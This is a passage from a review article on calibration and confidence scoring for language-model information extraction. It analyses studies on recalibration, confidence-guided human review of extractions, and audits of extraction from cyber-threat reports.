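These are averages over 15 entity benchmarks, 18 relation benchmarks and seven event benchmarks. The main text gives the final relation figure as 0.10. Most of the improvement came before the temperature refit, which is consistent with the diagnosis that the training weight had caused much of the error. F1 hardly changed because the correction keeps the candidates in nearly the same order and the new threshold selects almost the same ones.

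The measurements cover only the items CALON returned. The Brier score over all candidate pairs for relations was 0.157 before the changes and 0.158 after. Most of those pairs have no relation, so the score mainly reflects how the model handles such pairs. The tests also supplied the correct entities for relations and the correct triggers for event arguments. If CALON had to find these itself, its errors would make the returned items less accurate, and the ECE would probably be higher.

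### Bins and clustered scores

The studies above used different bins. Wang and colleagues used 15 of equal width, and Kumar used 10. Kamsteeg and colleagues set the number of bins to the square root of the number of items, about 44 for the product test set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal numbers of items, can change which method looks best. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of stated confidence, gives a similar warning. It uses 10 equal-width bins and adds smoothed plots that have no bin edges.

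A rough formula shows how much noise narrow bins add. Take a perfectly calibrated model tested on n items, spread evenly over B bins, with an accuracy of p in a typical bin. Each bin holds n/B items, so chance alone moves its measured accuracy by a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)B/n). The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, and therefore

expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n)

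For 267 items, each with a 0.8 probability of being correct, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected measured ECE of 0.02 with one bin, 0.06 with 10 and 0.14 with 50. Kumar's ECE of 0.034 after isotonic regression could therefore be due to chance in a sample of that size.

Clustered scores fill only a few bins, so this noise affects them less. On a small test set, ECE therefore favours a method that gives nearly everything the same score over one that spreads its scores out, although spread-out scores may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Resampling agreement is necessarily clustered because, as Kumar points out, five runs allow only six values. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, 89.5% of the agreement scores were five out of five, and the ECE of such scores mostly measures how often a unanimous answer is wrong. Stated confidence and token probability also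 clustered, with 86% of those scores above 0.8.

The choice of bins does not always matter. In Kim and Kang's experiment, computing ECE in other ways changed the gap between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287. Binning is worth checking when two methods differ by a few hundredths, but it cannot explain the difference between 0.245 and 0.075 in Kumar's table.

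### From one dataset to another

When a model's confidence hardly varies, its ECE depends on how difficult the dataset is, as it did for ChatGPT in 2023. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.014 for the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B on school mathematics problems and 0.38 on obscure factual questions. Higher accuracy can also make ECE worse. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, further training raised a model's F1 from 0.819 to 0.986, but a penalty on high confidence kept its average confidence near 0.84, so the model became underconfident and its ECE rose.

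Recalibration does not carry over reliably to other datasets either. Wang and colleagues chose CALON's relation threshold on the REBEL dataset, where recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.13 to 0.01. The same settings reduced it from 0.40 to 0.04 on a set of literary texts, but only from 0.49 to 0.27 on encyclopedia articles about AI. On news articles, the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.10. For event arguments, the ECE remained at 0.30 or more on six of the seven benchmarks.

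Confidence scores seem to keep their ranking better than their calibration when the documents change. Kumar applied the classifier trained on invoices to 828 fields from shop receipts. The AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, which is still useful, but the ECE was 0.237. A simple recalibration on labelled receipts reduced the ECE to 0.025.

Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough to recalibrate on a new kind of document. That looks too low, because the test used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits each recalibration on four fifths of the data, or about 660 of the 828 fields, and tests it on the remaining 165 or so.

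## Using confidence to choose what people check

Few organizations can have people check every extraction, so many want to check only the ones most likely to be wrong. Researchers can test how well confidence scores serve this purpose by counting the errors a reviewer finds when checking the least confident extractions first.

Suppose a model has filled in 1,000 fields, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer has time to check 100. If the reviewer picks fields at random, they can expect to find 5 errors and miss 45. In the table below, the rows between random and perfect order assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong fields form two bell curves of equal width.

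| Order of checking | AUROC | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 5 | 45 |
| Weak confidence score | 0.54 | 6 | 44 |
| Moderate confidence score | 0.74 | 16 | 34 |
| Strong confidence score | 0.93 | 36 | 14 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 50 | 0 |

A reviewer checking at random would need 720 checks to find 36 errors. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) reports values from 0.54 to 0.74 for stated confidence on financial documents. With such scores, the reviewer would find between 6 and 16 errors.

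Calibration helps people decide when to stop checking, though it does not change the order in which they check fields. If the 900 unchecked fields have a mean confidence of 98.4% and the scores are calibrated, about 14 errors remain, and a manager can decide whether that is acceptable.

### CONSTRUCT

Goh and Mueller designed CONSTRUCT (March 2026) to rank structured outputs from any model, including models that hide their token probabilities. A language model acting as verifier receives the original prompt, the document and the finished output, and judges them in five separate calls:

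1. Argue why the output might be wrong, then score the whole output from 0 to 100.
2. Score each field from 0 to 100.
3. Rate each field on a five-step scale, from "certain" (1) to "likely incorrect" (0).
4. List the fields that seem wrong, then score the whole output from 0 to 100.
5. Weigh the evidence for each field, list the doubtful ones, then score the whole output from 0 to 10.

The program converts all scores to a range from 0 to 1. In calls 4 and 5, a listed field gets 0.1 and an unlisted field 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its scores from calls 2 to 5. Suppose the verifier gives "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines" a score of 20, rates it "uncertain" (0.25), and lists it in call 4 but not in call 5. The field's final score is then (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.36. The document's score is the average of five numbers: the three whole-output scores, the harmonic mean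 of the field scores from call 2, and the harmonic mean of those from call 3.

These scores are meant for ranking. Goh and Mueller did not test whether 36% of fields with a score of 0.36 are correct.

They also built a benchmark because they found many errors in the reference answers of existing ones. Two of its four datasets are corrected versions of public data, and they wrote the other two. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two of the five models they tested. A document counts as correct only if every field is right.

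| Dataset | Fields | GPT-5, fields | GPT-5, documents | Gemini 3 Pro, fields | Gemini 3 Pro, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 7 | 94.9 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9 | 46.0 | 97.9 | 44.0 |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 77.0 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier, CONSTRUCT's document scores had the highest AUROC for all five models on all four datasets. They beat scores from a single call to a judging model and, where token log-probabilities were available, their average. The field scores also beat a method that judged each field in a separate call. Goh and Mueller show the AUROCs only in charts. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered the average AUROC by 3% to 6%, and adding more calls raised it by less than 1%.

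The comparison probably overstates CONSTRUCT's advantage somewhat. CONSTRUCT prompts its verifier to look for wrong, missing and unsupported values, while the competing judges got a general prompt for rating chatbot answers on helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. A single judge with a stricter prompt might have come closer to CONSTRUCT's results. The insurance set also seems very small. All its published accuracies are consistent with a set of 30 claims, and if that is its size, GPT-5 got only nine entirely right.

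Both authors work for Cleanlab, which has released the code and the benchmark. They report that finance and insurance companies use CONSTRUCT. Cleanlab therefore has a stake in the result, and an outside test would be valuable.

Goh and Mueller write that scores like these let teams handle 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest reliably. That works only if few documents contain errors to begin with. In their tests, GPT-5 made at least one error in 54% of the personal-data documents. Even with a perfect ranking, checking 5 documents out of 100 would leave 49 with errors. On the data tables, where Gemini 3 Pro did best, the same check would leave 18.

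### Two readings of the same invoice

Kumar's scorer for scanned documents (June 2026) adds evidence from outside the model. It uses two GPT-4o calls with different weaknesses. The first prompts GPT-4o for a value for each field on a list, and GPT-4o tends to invent values for fields absent from the document. The second prompts it for whatever values stand out, so it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. If only the first call returns a tax number, the number may be invented.

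The text-recognition software reports how clearly it could read each word. The scorer checks whether the extracted value appears in the recognized text, how sharp the image is around the value, and whether the values from the two calls came from the same part of the page. A trained classifier combines these signals with token probabilities into one score.

Kumar trained versions of the classifier on different groups of signals and tested them on the same 267 fields, of which 71 were wrong. In the table, average risk is the error rate among accepted fields, averaged over all levels of coverage (the area under the risk–coverage curve). A perfect ranking would have an average risk of 0.039.

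| Signals used | AUROC | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability, no training | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Position on the page and sharpness | 0.814 | 0.103 |
| Agreement between the two calls | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Detailed token statistics | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Text recognition | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Everything except the second call | 0.911 | 0.065 |
| Everything | 0.928 | 0.043 |

The text recognition signal alone did about as well as the token statistics, and combining them did better than either. Kumar concludes that the documents, not the model, cause most of the errors. That is plausible for poor scans, but a difference of 0.016 in AUROC on 71 errors is weak evidence for it.

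Kumar also describes the second call as the largest single gain, because it cut average risk by a third. However, an average risk of 0.043 is too low for an AUROC of 0.928. With that AUROC, the average wrong field would rank about 218th of 267, counting from the most confident, and the average risk would be at least 0.055. Unless Kumar calculated the area in an unusual way, the second call helped much less than the table suggests.

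Kumar reports that if people check the 20% of fields with the lowest confidence scores, the remaining 80% are 99.1% accurate. That figure is too high given the number of errors, because 71 fields were wrong and 20% is only 53 fields. Even if all 53 checks found an error, 18 errors would remain among the other 214 fields, for an accuracy of 91.6%. The 99.1% may apply to a smaller group of fields with very high confidence scores.

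### When a better ranking finds few extra errors

A better confidence ranking helps only if the current one wastes checks on correct facts. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a better ranking could help. They had language models extract facts, such as who works for whom, from 500 encyclopedia documents in Re-DocRED, a dataset with 96 relation types. They then ranked the facts in several ways and counted the errors among the lowest-ranked ones, assuming a reviewer would fix every error.

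The table shows the errors found among 8,696 facts from Qwen3.5-27B, of which 5,039 were wrong. The random row follows from these totals. The trained scorer uses 86 features of the extraction, including token probabilities and stated confidence. The second model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the document and judges whether it supports the fact.

| Ranking | 869 checks | 1,739 checks | 2,608 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
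| Random | 504 | 1,008 | 1,511 |
| Stated confidence | 791 | 1,521 | 2,212 |
| Second model's judgment | 825 | 1,599 | 2,325 |
| Trained scorer | 859 | 1,681 | 2,441 |
| Trained scorer plus second model | 858 | 1,697 | 2,489 |
| Perfect | 869 | 1,739 | 2,608 |

With 869 checks, the trained scorer was already finding an error in nearly 99% of them. If a ranking finds H of W errors in B checks, the most that any better ranking can add is

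min(B, W) − H

Here the difference is 869 − 859 = 10 errors. Adding the second model's judgment improved the AUROC, but the checks found one fewer error. With 2,608 checks there was more room for improvement, and adding the judgment led to 48 more errors being found.

These extractions were unusually bad, with 58% of the facts wrong. In the example with 1,000 fields, 100 checks guided by a moderate score find 16 of the 50 errors, so a better ranking could find up to 34 more. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer errors by removing wrong facts until 80% of those left were right. When 10% of the facts could be checked, the second model then added about 22 repairs for Qwen, up from none. For facts extracted by GPT-4.1, it added 56 repairs, up from 9. Better confidence scores should therefore matter more as extraction improves.

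A higher AUROC did not reliably lead to more repairs. In a version of the audit that also let reviewers correct entities, adding the second model's judgment raised the AUROC for GPT-4.1's facts from 0.879 to 0.929. With a budget of 20%, this changed 1,355 decisions about what to review. 670 of these changes helped and 643 did harm, for a net gain of 27 repairs. On two further sets of 500 documents, GPT-4.1's net gains were similar, at 32 and 31 repairs. For Qwen, the gains at that budget were too small to distinguish from zero.

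### Errors that one correction does not repair

In a knowledge graph, many facts can share an entity. If the graph confuses Tarnwick Lines with another company, correcting that one link might repair six facts. But if two of the six also have the wrong relation, the correction repairs only four. Ranking corrections by the chance that the entity is wrong times the number of facts that use it can therefore overestimate how many facts a correction would repair.

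Lin and colleagues found that this shortcut did more harm than good. When they combined facts from different documents, more than a quarter of the wrong facts needed more than one repair. On the Qwen facts from one of the further sets, with a budget of 20%, reviewing single facts left 4,057 errors, adding entity corrections ranked by the shortcut left 4,251, and a plan that counted only complete repairs left 3,987.

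Lin and colleagues count a wrong fact as repaired even if the reviewer deletes it instead of correcting it. When they counted corrections separately, the second model's judgment increased repaired GPT-4.1 facts from 1,658 to 1,685 but reduced corrected facts from 345 to 288. The graph contained fewer errors, but reviewers had deleted more facts that they could have corrected.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose that people first check errors that are easy to fix. They built 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and simulated checking 144 of them. Ranking the answers by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong ones unchecked. Ranking them by risk, severity and ease of repair left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with 144 checks. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors selected by the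 combined ranking, compared with only about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

The advantage depends heavily on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix. Park and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of error are easy to fix, and their rules for a successful repair divide errors in nearly the same way. They count a wrong number as repairable, but never an overstated conclusion. A reviewer who spots an overstated conclusion can at least withhold it, but the measure doesn't count that as a benefit.

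### What simulated review cannot show

A simulation usually assumes that a reviewer corrects every error they check and never spoils a correct field. Let s be the share of checked errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of checked correct fields that they spoil. With W errors in total, B checks and H errors among the checked fields,

errors left = W − sH + f(B − H)

With the strong confidence score in the first example, W is 50, B is 100 and H is 36. A perfect reviewer leaves 14 errors. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors in the checked fields and spoils 2% of the correct ones leaves about 22. A reviewer who defers to the model and corrects only 20% leaves about 43, even without spoiling anything, which is hardly better than a perfect reviewer who checks fields at random.

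Lin and colleagues reran their audits with repairs that failed 15% or 30% of the time, and planning for complete repairs still left fewer errors than reviewing single facts. But the simulated failures were random, whereas real reviewers may be most likely to miss the errors that look most plausible. The simulation also did not include new errors that reviewers introduce.

A reviewer who sees only a list of extractions also cannot find what the model left out. The documents in the knowledge-graph study contained 17,284 reference facts. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the best recall, found 3,860 of them, and all five model setups together found 6,131. Even if people checked and repaired every extraction from all five, about 65% of the reference facts would still be missing. This problem is smaller for forms with fixed fields, because an empty field can have a score too, while a list of relations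 has no empty fields to score. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, GPT-4.1-mini failed to extract the company Crestview, and CONSTRUCT gave the empty company field a score of 0.05.

Simulations also treat the reference annotations as correct and complete. Lin and colleagues had two other language models examine samples of the extracted facts that had been marked wrong. Those models judged that 20.5% of Qwen's facts and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's were supported by the documents but missing from the annotations. A careful human reviewer would keep such facts, but the simulation counts deleting them as a success. No human checked the two models' judgments.

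### Expert ratings of insurance claims

A June 2026 study of insurance claims seems to offer good evidence for using confidence to choose what people review. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a system built mainly on GPT-4o mini to extract 14 variables, such as injury severity and litigation risk, from injury claim files. They report more than 95% agreement with human experts when confidence was above 0.85, and about 85% when it was between 0.70 and 0.85. They say that scores below 0.70 correctly flagged cases for manual review, but they give no agreement rate for that range. They conclude that insurers could process high-confidence cases without human intervention.

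That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. The test had only 20 claims, all synthetic, and the study does not report how many values fell in each confidence band. If the top band held 20 values and the experts agreed with 19, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate would run from 75% to 99.9%.

The experts, two pharmacists, also rated each of the system's answers from 1 to 5. An expert who reads "moderate severity" may accept it even if they would have chosen "major" on their own. A better test would have had them fill in the variables before seeing the system's answers, then compared the two.

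Lieberthal and colleagues also do not explain how they calculated the agreement rates. Each confidence score applies to a single variable, but the two pharmacists rated whole claims, and the study does not describe how those ratings were converted into agreement on single variables. The pharmacists rated each claim on ten general qualities, such as accuracy, reasoning and safety, which produced 200 pairs of ratings. They differed by at least two points in 38 pairs, and a third reviewer settled these cases. The study lists comparing confidence with actual accuracy as future work.

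The claim files were probably easier than real ones. A language model wrote each claim's documents from a shared summary of the case so that they would be consistent. Lieberthal and colleagues warn that real files contain scanning errors, odd abbreviations and ambiguities that their test files may lack.

### Timing reviewers on land records

Better evidence comes from a system in government use in Bangladesh. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to read handwritten land registers. They measured the time real operators took and the errors that remained after the operators checked the model's drafts.

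Confidence determines how closely a person checks each page. The system uses the lowest token probability in each field as that field's confidence. If every field has a confidence of at least 0.99 and no automatic rule raises a warning, the page gets a quick check, in which the reviewer compares the values with the scan and confirms them with one keypress. Every other page gets a full review, field by field. A second person approves every record.

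On 5,122 index pages from villages not in the training data, the confidence rule sent 53% to a quick check. Of these 2,702 pages, 19 (0.7%) contained an error, compared with about 27% of the pages sent to full review. The rule thus sent 97% of the faulty pages to full review.

In five of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of the pages sent to a quick check were correct, and the lowest figure was 96%. Munim and colleagues had also chosen the threshold of 0.99 after looking at some of the test villages. When they instead picked the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on a separate set of villages, accuracy in the test villages was 98.7%. They recommend a stricter threshold and an audit of quick-checked pages for each new village.

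In the timing study, four operators each worked on 30 index pages and 30 full records. They typed half from the scan and checked the model's drafts for the other half.

| | Index pages | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with typing, all pages | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Speed, quick check | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Speed, full review | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Fully correct after typing | 56 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
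| Fully correct after checking a draft | 59 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Accuracy did not fall, although 60 pages are too few to show that checking index pages is more accurate than typing them. The low figures for full records come mainly from the owners' details, about 150 characters that had to match the reference exactly. The reference is an earlier typed transcription, and the model was trained on transcriptions of the same kind. Its drafts may therefore share the reference's spelling conventions, which would favour the checked records.

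Having a draft at all seems to account for most of the time saved on index pages. Operators were 2.9 times faster even on pages that got a full review, and only slightly faster than that on pages that got a quick check. Munim and colleagues did not include a group that fully reviewed every draft, so the study cannot show how much time the confidence scores saved or how many errors the quick checks missed that a full review would have caught.

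They also did not measure whether, after months of quick checks, reviewers start accepting drafts without looking at them. This is a real risk because, at the test's error rate, a reviewer would see only one faulty page in about 142.

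## Audits on full-length threat reports

Security analysts read threat reports, often thousands of words long, that describe how a group of hackers attacked its targets. Two audits, from 2025 and 2026, tested whether language models could extract the main facts from the same public collection of these reports. The first audit found a precision of about 70% for the software vulnerabilities the hackers exploited, and the second found about 6%. Much of this gap comes from what each audit counted as a correct answer, which also affects how badly calibrated the models look.

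### The collection and its reference answers

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) built the collection for *Software Updates Strategies*, a study of how quickly companies need to update their software. They used more than 500 technical reports and blog posts to record attack campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. Each entry gives the group, the date of the campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited (which have catalogue numbers called CVE identifiers) and the attack method, meaning how the group first got in.

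One report, on a group called APT12, first mentions malware that the group used between 2011 and 2014, then describes an August 2014 email to a Taiwanese ministry with a Word file that exploited CVE-2012-0158. The earlier attacks are only background, so the entry lists August 2014, CVE-2012-0158, and spear phishing (a deceptive email aimed at a particular victim) with an attachment.

Two researchers read each report independently, and a third resolved their differences. The two readers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 1.00 for vulnerabilities, 0.98 for dates and 0.86 for attack methods. The researchers left out vulnerabilities that a report mentioned only in connection with past campaigns or related examples. Di Tizio and colleagues had rejected an automatic tool because it collected every identifier in the text. In a report covering several groups,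 it had linked one group to vulnerabilities that the group had not exploited.

If two reports on a campaign listed different vulnerabilities, the researchers recorded both, so the reference can include a vulnerability that is missing from the one report a model is given. The reference has no vulnerability for 190 of the 352 campaigns, so the correct answer for those is an empty list and any identifier the model returns is an error.

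### Precision and recall in the 2025 audit

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports, which averaged 3,009 words and ran to 21,569 at the longest. According to the second audit, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), the precision claimed for earlier extraction systems, 83% to 97%, was measured on inputs of only 18 to 106 words.

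The prompt of Mezzi and colleagues told the model to act as a threat analyst, listed the steps, and restricted the attack method to a fixed set of names. These are the results without examples:

| Item | GPT-4o, precision / recall | Gemini 1.5 Pro, precision / recall | Mistral Large 2, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
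| Vulnerabilities | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Attack methods | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

Precision equals recall in the first two rows because each report has one group and one campaign, so a wrong answer counts as both a false extraction and a miss. Mezzi and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for real work, partly because even at their best recall, the models missed one in ten vulnerabilities.

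They also concluded that worked examples and fine-tuning did not seem to help, which is too sweeping. Adding examples to the prompt raised all three models' F1 for vulnerabilities by 0.03 to 0.06, but lowered F1 for the attacking group by 0.03 to 0.07. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 for attack methods from 0.71 to 0.87 but made all three models worse at naming the group. The main results after fine-tuning are identical for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 in all twelve cells, which suggests a copying error.

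### When ECE and the Brier score disagree

Mezzi and colleagues could get token probabilities from only one of the three models, GPT-4o, so their calibration results cover only that model. GPT-4o returned its answers in JSON, with a separate section for each kind of item. The researchers multiplied the token probabilities within a section to get a confidence score.

| Item | No examples, ECE / Brier | With examples, ECE / Brier | Fine-tuned, ECE / Brier |
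|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack methods | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

Without examples, attack methods have the best ECE of the four items and the worst Brier score. The two measures can diverge because the Brier score also penalizes uncertainty that is perfectly calibrated. If all items in a bin have the same confidence, then

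Brier score in the bin = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

ECE measures only the gap between accuracy and confidence. The second term of the Brier score remains even when that gap is zero, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time therefore has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25.

This accounts for only part of the difference in the attack-method results. In a bin with a gap of d, the Brier score can be at most 0.25 + 0.75d, and averaging over the bins gives

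Brier ≤ 0.25 + 0.75 × ECE

With an ECE of 0.13, the Brier score can be at most 0.35 if confidence is constant within each bin. If confidence varies within bins, the maximum is about 0.40 for ten bins of equal width, still below the reported 0.46. The attack-method scores with examples and after fine-tuning also exceed their maximums. Either the bins were so wide that large errors in opposite directions cancelled out, or the two measures used different items or different definitions of a correct answer.

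If the Brier score is right, GPT-4o's confidence scores for attack methods were much worse than assigning 50% to every answer, and the low ECE is no reason to trust those scores.

ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so it cannot by itself support Mezzi and colleagues' conclusion that the models are overconfident. With examples, GPT-4o's precision on vulnerabilities rose from 0.67 to 0.74, and its ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.35. If precision measures accuracy here and GPT-4o had been overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence with examples would have been 0.74 + 0.35 = 1.09, but confidence cannot exceed 1. The figures would fit an underconfident model whose mean confidence was 0.39 both with and without examples. That is plausible, because a product of many token probabilities tends to be low.

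### Ten runs with nearly the same average

Mezzi and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed. They calculated precision, recall and F1 for each run, then used the ten values of each metric to calculate an interval for its average. They took any width above zero as a sign of inconsistency. For extraction, no interval was wider than 0.03.

A steady average across runs does not show that individual answers are stable. The same limit applies to the five runs in the medical repeat of the ChatGPT study. Suppose a model names the right campaign for 72 of 100 reports in each of two runs. The runs may have only 44 correct reports in common, in which case the answers to the other 56 changed between right and wrong. To detect this, the researchers would have had to compare the answers report by report.

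The intervals also do not show how the models would do on other reports. With about 105 reports in the test portion (30% of the collection), an accuracy of 0.72 has a sampling error of about nine points either way. The intervals look too narrow even for the same reports, since GPT-4o's score of 0.72 on campaigns in the main test with examples falls outside the interval of 0.69 to 0.70 from the ten runs.

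### The effect of document length

The 2025 audit is good evidence about performance on long reports, but it does not isolate the effect of length. The earlier systems that scored higher used different models and were evaluated on different texts with different scoring rules. A direct test would give a model the same report twice, once in full and once cut down to the relevant passage.

Evidence from other fields is mixed, and it shows that scores need not drop sharply on long documents. In the business-document benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60 points lower on long documents than on short ones, but the system from the researchers' own company fell only from 96.6% to 94.4%.

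In *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a hospital discharge summary and a medical concept, such as kidney failure, and asked whether the summary supported the concept. Accuracy was practically unrelated to the length of the summary, with a correlation of 0.02 (90% interval −0.03 to 0.07). However, the test included a supported concept only if two earlier OpenAI models had both missed it. This would have removed easy cases in short summaries, which could hide an effect of length.

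*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance in mathematics, question answering and programming fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed.

Length probably matters most when a longer document requires a longer answer. Gemini often cut long lists short, while GPT-5 had to give only one verdict per summary, regardless of its length.

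Longer threat reports can mention more vulnerabilities from other attacks. If a report contains one vulnerability that the group exploited and b others, a model that returns them all has a precision of 1/(1 + b). Even if the model copies every identifier correctly, its precision is 0.50 when b is 1 and 0.07 when b is 14.

### Six percent precision under a different scope

Qian published the second audit in October 2026. It covers 315 reports from the same collection and tests two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much more expensive OpenAI model, served as a control in some of the tests. These are the results on the 93 test reports:

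| Item | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, precision / recall | GLM-5.3-Flash, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.88 |
| Attack methods | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.81 |

The models found most of the reference items but also returned many that were not in the reference. GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15.1 vulnerability identifiers per report, while the reference never had more than two for any report.

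In Qian, every mention that a model extracted counted as a prediction, but the reference listed only the main entities of each campaign. The prompt in the earlier 2025 audit asked for the vulnerabilities that the group had exploited. Qian attributes that audit's precision of 0.67 to 0.72 to its narrower scope and warns against comparing the two sets of scores. Scores for attack methods should not be compared either, because the audits defined attack methods differently.

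In one of Qian's experiments, precision depended strongly on the number of items returned. When a new output format allowed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to return at most three items, its precision on vulnerabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.38, but its average F1 per report rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. The limit removed many wrong identifiers but did not make the model much better at picking the right one.

Asking the models for only the main entities raised average F1 on attacking groups from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM-5.3-Flash. On vulnerabilities, average F1 rose by less than 0.02.

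GPT-6.1-Sol had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90 on vulnerabilities. Qian takes this as evidence that better models do not close the reliability gap. But when models of such different strength all have a precision of about 0.06, the cause may be something they share, such as the instructions and the scoring. A fairer test would have asked the stronger model for only the vulnerabilities that the group exploited in this campaign.

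Scoring rules strongly affect results throughout this field. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) scored the output of ten systems on threat reports under eight different rules. The F1 of one unchanged set of predictions ranged from 0.16 to 0.70 depending on the rule, and 11 of the 45 pairwise rankings between systems reversed.

### How scope raises the calibration error

Like the matching rule, scope affects ECE by changing which answers count as correct. Suppose a model extracts 15 identifiers from a report and gives each 90% confidence. One is for the vulnerability the group exploited in this campaign, three more are relevant to the attack, and 11 belong to older attacks.

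| What counts as correct | Correct | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main vulnerability of the campaign | 1 of 15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Any vulnerability relevant to the attack | 4 of 15 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Any vulnerability mentioned in the report | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

On the test reports, stated confidence in vulnerabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.84 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.88 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about what confidence near 90% and accuracy near 6% would produce. In the 2025 audit, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.28 on vulnerabilities. Accuracy differed by about 0.6 between the audits, enough to account for the whole difference in ECE. The audits also used different sources of confidence, since Qian had no access to token probabilities. The figures therefore do not show that the newer models are worse calibrated than GPT-4o.

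### What the false positives were

To find out what the models were extracting, Qian drew 360 extractions and had two other language models label them. The labels recorded whether the item appeared in the report, whether it was relevant to this attack, and whether its relation to the attack was right. Qian then weighted the sample to represent the full output:

| Category | Weighted share |
|---|---|
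| Background mention, not part of this attack | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack but not in the reference | 19.9% |
| Relevant and in the reference | 10.0% |
| In the reference but judged not relevant | 2.7% |
| No support in the text | 1.2% |
| Unresolved, or wrong relation | 0.6% |

Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but 12.7% of the items match the reference and so are not false positives. Excluding those matches, background mentions make up about 75% of the errors, relevant but unannotated items 23%, and unsupported items a little over 1%.

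The models rarely invented anything. A separate check of all the vulnerabilities found that more than 99% of the false positives appeared somewhere in the report. The main fault was that the models collected identifiers whether or not they belonged to the attack in question. Di Tizio and colleagues had seen the same fault in the automatic tool.

The narrow reference only partly explains the low precision. If relevant but unannotated items counted as correct, and irrelevant reference items did not, accuracy would rise from 12.7% to 29.9%. Most of the output would still be wrong, and a model that was 80% to 90% confident would still be overconfident by at least 50 percentage points.

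These shares depend on the judgment of language models. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.68 on relevance, which rose to 0.79 when Qian left out the borderline cases. The preregistered agreement target of 0.70 applied to the second figure, which is higher because it omits the hardest cases. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found language models unreliable at classifying failures in this field and kept people involved. Hakim and Song found that a language-model judge agreed with human reviewers far more often than mechanical matching rules did, but their judge had to decide whether two records matched, which is probably easier than deciding whether a vulnerability belongs to an attack.

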